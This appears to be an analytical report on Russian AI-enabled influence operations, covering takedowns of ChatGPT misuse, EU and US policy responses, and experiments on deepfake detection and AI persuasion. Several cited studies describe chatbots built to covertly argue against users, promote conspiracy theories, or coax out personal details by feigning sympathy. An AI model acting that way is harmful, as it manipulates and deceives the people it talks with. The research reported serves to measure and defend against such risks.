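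Russia has its own large language models, including GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT. Many pro-Russian activists dislike them. For *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, Wallner, Copeland and Giustozzi (2025) searched Telegram and other channels for discussions of AI among Russian state-linked groups, hackers and influencers. They found users complaining that Russian chatbots gave worse answers than ChatGPT and avoided political questions. One user joked that GigaChat froze when asked which seaside regions Russians would like to move to, because Crimea was on the list.

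In the same study, Wallner and colleagues found a channel recruiting "neural network artists" who had experience with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, two Western image generators, and could "control generation rather than rely on luck". They concluded that dissatisfaction with Russian models had sustained a preference for Western ones. Their evidence comes from activists and mid-level operators, and they did not try to establish what senior intelligence officers plan or use.

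RUSI's related commentary, *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, slightly overstates the case by stating as fact that Russian AI tools rely on foreign technology such as GPT and Midjourney. The longer study reports this as an allegation by Telegram users about the chatbot of one telephone company, Megafon.

AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can see what operators type. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but operators reach it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described accounts, seemingly run by a Russian marketing company, that used other firms' AI tools to make videos. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), also from OpenAI, adds that the operators used ChatGPT to write the instructions for those tools. In February 2026 the company banned accounts linked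 to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). According to Hanhijärvi, Google reported in January 2025 that Russia-linked accounts had used its tools to research the news and learn how to build a chatbot.

These reports show that Russian operators borrow tools, but not how often they do without them. OpenAI sees only its own customers, so it would not notice someone who used GigaChat or ran a free model such as Stable Diffusion on a private computer. The clearest exception to claim 1 is Meliorator, the custom software RT needed to run its bot accounts, though the project did not need a new AI model.

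Russian influence operations have mostly used other developers' AI for routine work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website relied on older methods. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 had already appeared elsewhere, some under other authors' names. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated.

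In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a larger Russian operation in Latin America, which it called Dark Clark (OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). The operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

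OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far they spread beyond their own accounts. In May 2024, none of the five operations it had disrupted, two of them Russian, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Burke Institute operation scored at the lower end of 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached 5.

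The higher score is weak evidence that AI made operations more effective. OpenAI found that efforts to place stories in established media reached more people than efforts built on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Dark Clark probably did better because it had real researchers and access to newspapers. OpenAI said the operation closely resembled operations from before AI, except that some of the work was easier.

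### Platforms and targeted advertising

Claim 8 depended on a move to decentralised applications, but operators have so far stayed on ordinary platforms. Of the content EEAS recorded in 2025, 88 percent was on X. Incidents aimed at Ukraine and eastern Europe often appeared on Telegram, and those aimed at particular African countries often appeared in Facebook groups. Before the Czech election, hundreds of anonymous TikTok accounts spread pro-Kremlin stories.

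X's share is almost certainly overstated. EEAS attributed it partly to easier access to data and the ease of creating false accounts, and noted that most other large platforms restrict what researchers can see. The count may understate the importance of Telegram in particular, where the channels linked to the Burke Institute had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute's official accounts on other platforms had few followers.

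One company controls Telegram, so it is not decentralised in Meserole and Polyakova's sense, despite its reputation for leaving content alone. In December 2024 the company blocked several Russian state media channels for users in EU countries. Bluesky, where Matryoshka has also posted, comes closer because its design allows other organisations to host accounts, but most of its users still depend on the company's own servers and moderators. The condition attached to claim 8 has not come about because an operator who wants a large audience has little reason to move to a service that few people use.

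Removal is difficult because a network can replace what a platform deletes. The EEAS described the creation of false news sites and social media profiles as nearly continuous. Stop News had returned to ChatGPT a year after OpenAI first wrote about it.

Russia has also continued to buy advertisements, the basic tool of precision propaganda. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found in 2024 that one pro-Russian network's advertisements on Meta's platforms had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany in about seven months. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates Western news sites. The department said the campaign had bought social media advertisements, some made with AI. The campaign's internal plans listed audiences such as swing-state residents, American Jews and video gamers. China Observers' *Europe's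 Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* reports that before Poland's 2025 presidential election, the state research institute NASK flagged political advertisements that might have had foreign funding.

This confirms the intention to target, but the plans are cruder than Polyakova's district-by-district scenario. EEAS found that operators mainly used AI to maintain a constant supply of content, and summed up the aim as "not precision but presence". The closest match to her scenario is a system from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with close ties to the state. According to leaked documents described by Hanhijärvi, the system tracks individual users' moods, writes messages to suit them and can converse with them in real time. The documents link GoLaxy to operations against Taiwan and Hong Kong.

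### What governments did

*Weapons of the Weak*, which Brookings published in November 2018, recommended money for research, a review by the US government and consequences that adversaries would know about in advance. Congress acted on the first two. In December 2019 it ordered the director of national intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and approved a prize for detection tools. A year later it told the National Science Foundation to support research on recognising the output of generative adversarial networks. As for consequences, President Trump had already signed an order in September 2018 that provided for sanctions on foreigners who interfered in US elections.

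The EU moved more slowly but has gone further. By March 2026 it had listed about 150 people and organisations for information manipulation under its Ukraine sanctions, 12 people under its Belarus sanctions, and more than 50 people and organisations under its sanctions on Russian destabilising activities. The last set, created only in October 2024, is the most relevant here because it was designed for this kind of conduct. Those listed include the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger, and John Mark Dougan of CopyCop. Sanctions can freeze assets and cut off services in Europe, but Dougan lives in Moscow and may have little to lose in Europe. All member states must also agree to each new listing.

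The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as coordinated manipulation, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for withholding data from researchers and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. The AI Act requires a clear indication that content is AI-generated. Russian operators have good reason to ignore that rule, so its value depends on what AI companies and platforms can mark or detect without the operators' help. Meta began to label AI content in May 2024, but PISM noted that the system relied mainly on users to declare it.

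EEAS's March 2026 report also contains what it calls a deterrence playbook, which divides an operation into stages, from hiring and finance, through buying domains and accounts, to spreading content. For each stage, it identifies suitable measures, such as sanctions, police action, platform rules or public exposure. The aim is to make operations no longer worthwhile for the people who fund them.

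This is close to the declared consequences the Brookings paper called for, but it came eight years later, and its full use depends on governments that EEAS does not control. Russia has not been deterred so far. EEAS expected Russia's budget for state-controlled media to rise by 7 percent in 2026, to about €1.56 billion, though much of that pays for openly Russian outlets rather than covert operations.

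European governments have become better at preparing for elections, partly because Russian campaigns follow a pattern. According to EEAS, these campaigns first discredit leaders, then exploit domestic quarrels and finally attack the integrity of the vote. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, EEAS monitored Russian activity, published examples of the methods and helped to train officials and journalists, according to a separate review of its own work (EEAS, 2026). Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority, which is consistent with a successful defence, but the review does not measure how much the EU's help contributed. In Poland, NASK reported more than 46,000 cases of disinformation to social media platforms, a sign of both its capacity and the size of the task.

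The United States cut back its defences against foreign influence during the same period. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the smaller office that had replaced it, saying it had cost more than $50 million a year and had helped to censor Americans. Attorney General Pam Bondi had already disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to free staff for other priorities and end what she called a risk of abuse by prosecutors. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which her office described as redundant.

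Supporters of the closures cited the Global Engagement Center's grants to organisations that rated news sites, because conservative American outlets blamed such ratings for lost advertising. James Rubin, who had led the centre, called closing its successor unilateral disarmament towards Russia and China. Other critics of the closures replied that the centre's job was to counter foreign propaganda, not to police Americans' speech. The dispute over grants is a reason to limit whom such an office may fund, but it does little to justify disbanding an FBI unit that investigated foreign operatives.

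The government could evidently still detect Russian activity after the closures, since members of Congress saw a classified report on it before the 2026 midterms. But US agencies did not issue a public warning like the one in 2024, and the closures may not be the reason.

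## What experiments show about detection, persuasion and trust

Polyakova expected Russia to turn to AI partly because its 2016 operation against the United States had been cheap. In her November 2018 paper for Brookings, she put the cost at about four million dollars and wrote that this "produced high returns". The cost estimate is rough but reasonable. Her evidence for the returns is weaker, because she counts people who could have seen Russian material, whether or not it changed what they thought or did.

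### What Russia got for four million dollars

Most of the money went to the Internet Research Agency, which had a budget of about $1.25 million a month in 2016, according to the US Justice Department. More than 80 of its 800 to 900 employees worked on English-language operations, so Polyakova attributed about 10 percent of the budget to that work, or $125,000 a month and $3 million over two years. She added $100,000 for Facebook advertisements, $4,700 for Google advertisements and $50,000 for a trip to the United States by two agents posing as tourists.

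These items come to about $3.15 million. The remaining $850,000 or so has to cover everything she did not price separately, including some 36,000 automated Twitter accounts and the hacking of the Democrats. The estimate assumes that the 2016 budget applied in both years and that English-speaking staff cost no more than other staff.

Polyakova compared this cost with the 125 million Americans the agency's content reached on Facebook, which works out to about three cents per person. But Facebook's figure included everyone who might have seen at least one item over two years, so someone who scrolled past a single post counted as much as someone who read the agency's pages every day.

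Eady and colleagues looked directly for an effect of the Russian campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked how they had voted. Twitter had published data on the Russian accounts, so the researchers could count how many of the agency's posts had appeared in each person's feed.

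One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the agency mostly reached people who probably already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

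Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. The central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. The researchers compared the upper limit with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they called his closest win, but his margins were smaller in Pennsylvania (0.72 points) and Michigan (0.23 points).

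The correction matters less than it seems, because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. A shift of 0.78 points among users would have moved about 0.16 percent of the electorate. If all those people had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin would have changed by about a third of a point. That could have decided Michigan, but Clinton needed to win all three states.

The study cannot rule out other effects. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so an unmeasured difference between users could have hidden an effect. They also could not tell which posts people read, and they did not study Facebook or the hacked emails.

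### Detecting a fake and debunking it

Claim 3 was that fakes would escape detection and that nobody could debunk them in real time. The 2018 argument for the first part was that a generator learns to evade a detector by training against it. In a 2019 paper for Brookings, Alex Engler gave an example of detection research helping forgers. Researchers at the University at Albany noticed that people in deepfakes blinked irregularly, and within months new deepfakes had corrected the flaw. Engler guessed that undetectable deepfakes would arrive within a decade, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2029.

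A forger can train a generator to evade an investigator's detector only if the forger has access to that detector, so Engler advised researchers to publish their detectors less freely. The forger must also be able to retrain the generator. Operators who rely on a commercial video service usually can't, because they have no access to the underlying model.

In recent tests, detectors have failed for the simpler reason that their developers trained and tested them on unrepresentative fakes. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), researchers at the non-profit TrueMedia.org and several universities collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower on the video, 48 percent lower on the audio and 45 percent lower on the images than in older academic tests. Commercial detectors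 did better but did not match human forensic analysts. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that most detectors struggled with real political deepfakes from social media.

Ordinary viewers can spot some fakes. Matthew Groh and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 participants for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024). People distinguished real political speeches from invented ones more accurately when they could watch and listen than when they only read the words. Audio and video gave people extra clues in these experiments, although Polyakova had expected them to make disinformation more dangerous. The clues were already weakening, since fakes voiced by the best speech software were harder to spot than fakes voiced by actors.

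These tests all measure whether someone can spot a fake from the recording alone. Many of the hoaxes described earlier were exposed in other ways. Zelensky personally answered the surrender video, and a journalist explained the Klitschko call by finding the original footage. Checking the source can work even when the picture is perfect, but it takes time, and the false videos about James Talarico gained hundreds of thousands of views within a day. It is also much harder when a fake reaches one person in private, as it did with Senator Cardin, who had only the conversation to judge by.

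### Persuasion by article and by conversation

Wack and colleagues' study of the site DC Weekly is the closest thing to a field test of Russian AI propaganda. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from outlets such as RT almost word for word. They then began rewriting articles with OpenAI's GPT-3, and daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers cannot rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time.

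A survey experiment with 880 American adults tested the persuasiveness of twenty of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before it adopted AI and ten from after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI helped the operators publish more but did not make their articles more convincing.

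Conversing with a language model changes people's views more than reading a message it wrote. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

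Claim 4 was that chatbots would succeed by exploiting emotions, but this study suggests that they persuade mainly through information. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Appeals to a participant's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

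*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

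Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which helps anyone spreading disinformation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A chatbot could substantially raise or lower their belief in it, depending on its instructions. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the chatbot to provide only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theory.

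Most of the effect on opinions fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. The conditions also favoured persuasion, because participants were paid and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent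 of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. However, neither treatment quite matches a Russian operation. A false American persona on social media hides its identity but can argue openly, so if people keep talking to it, its effect could fall between the two results.

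Less evidence supports the prediction that chatbots would extract secrets. Xiao Zhan and colleagues tested a milder version on 502 participants in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025). Chatbots designed to obtain personal details got significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots. The most effective approach was social, with the chatbot offering sympathy and seeming to share in return. This is much closer to Polyakova's idea than the persuasion results are. But the participants were members of the public with little reason to be on guard, whereas an intelligence officer has training and a legal duty to keep secrets.

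### Targeting, votes and effects too small to measure

Claim 5 was that precisely targeted messages would change how people voted. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to personalise a conversation. All three used participants' stated views, and two also used details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. Argyle (2025) also found that tailored messages had little benefit over a single generic one. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages based on psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

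These experiments cover only the part of Polyakova's scenario in which messages are tailored to the person. She also imagined an operation that would choose the districts where discouraging people from voting would matter most. Even a generic message could affect a close race if it reached the right voters. None of these studies measured whether a foreign operation could keep people from voting.

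AI can influence what people say about candidates. In an experiment with American voters, talking with AI for about six minutes shifted support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

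The link between opinion and action is less reliable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that change opinions most are not always those that lead people to act. In a separate test by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither had a detectable effect when people made a new donation decision four and a half months later. Giving away part of a small bonus is also a much easier decision than changing a vote.

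*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have AI tools, so the tools' influence should be visible by now if laboratory results carried over to politics. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that influence may be harder to achieve outside the laboratory.

In a commentary for RUSI, Antonio Giustozzi similarly questions whether Russian operations decided the 2016 US election or Romania's 2024 presidential election, whose first round the country's constitutional court annulled. But he accepts that Russia's Wagner Group weakened French influence in Africa, which he attributes to the group's work with local media and influencers.

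The best reply to this scepticism is that an effect too small for these studies to detect could still decide an election. Even the one percentage point that Velez and colleagues measured is larger than Trump's margin in any of the three states that Clinton needed. Repeated exposure over years could also have an effect that a study of a few weeks or months would miss. An effect that nobody can measure remains possible, but it is not evidence for Polyakova's prediction of a "significant impact on voting behavior".

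### Trust in genuine recordings

Russia may gain more from its reputation for influence than from its posts. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so encourage doubts about the election. Giustozzi also thinks Western media help Russia by exaggerating its influence, though he thinks this does little to achieve Russia's specific aims.

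Claim 6 went much further and predicted that people would lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether video is unusually deceptive in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They showed invented scandals about a politician to a representative sample of Americans in two experiments with 5,750 participants. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed it, but text and audio versions of the same scandals were about as convincing.

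Deepfakes may cause doubt more often than false belief. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers unsure than to mislead them, and this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. The experiment measured trust immediately afterwards, so it does not show whether the decline lasted.

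John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve political videos, including genuine ones, but no better at telling real videos from fake ones. A government that publicises the threat of deepfakes could therefore add to the distrust it wants to prevent.

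This distrust makes the liar's dividend possible. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) through five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a hypothetical response from the politician involved. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic largely failed when participants had seen a video of the scandal, and it did not reduce their general trust in the media.

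People therefore still treated video as evidence when researchers ran these experiments, before the most realistic video generators became widely available. As convincing fakes become familiar, people may start to accept the same excuse for video. Polyakova predicted that deepfakes, responsive chatbots and precise targeting would be used together, and none of the experiments tested that combination.
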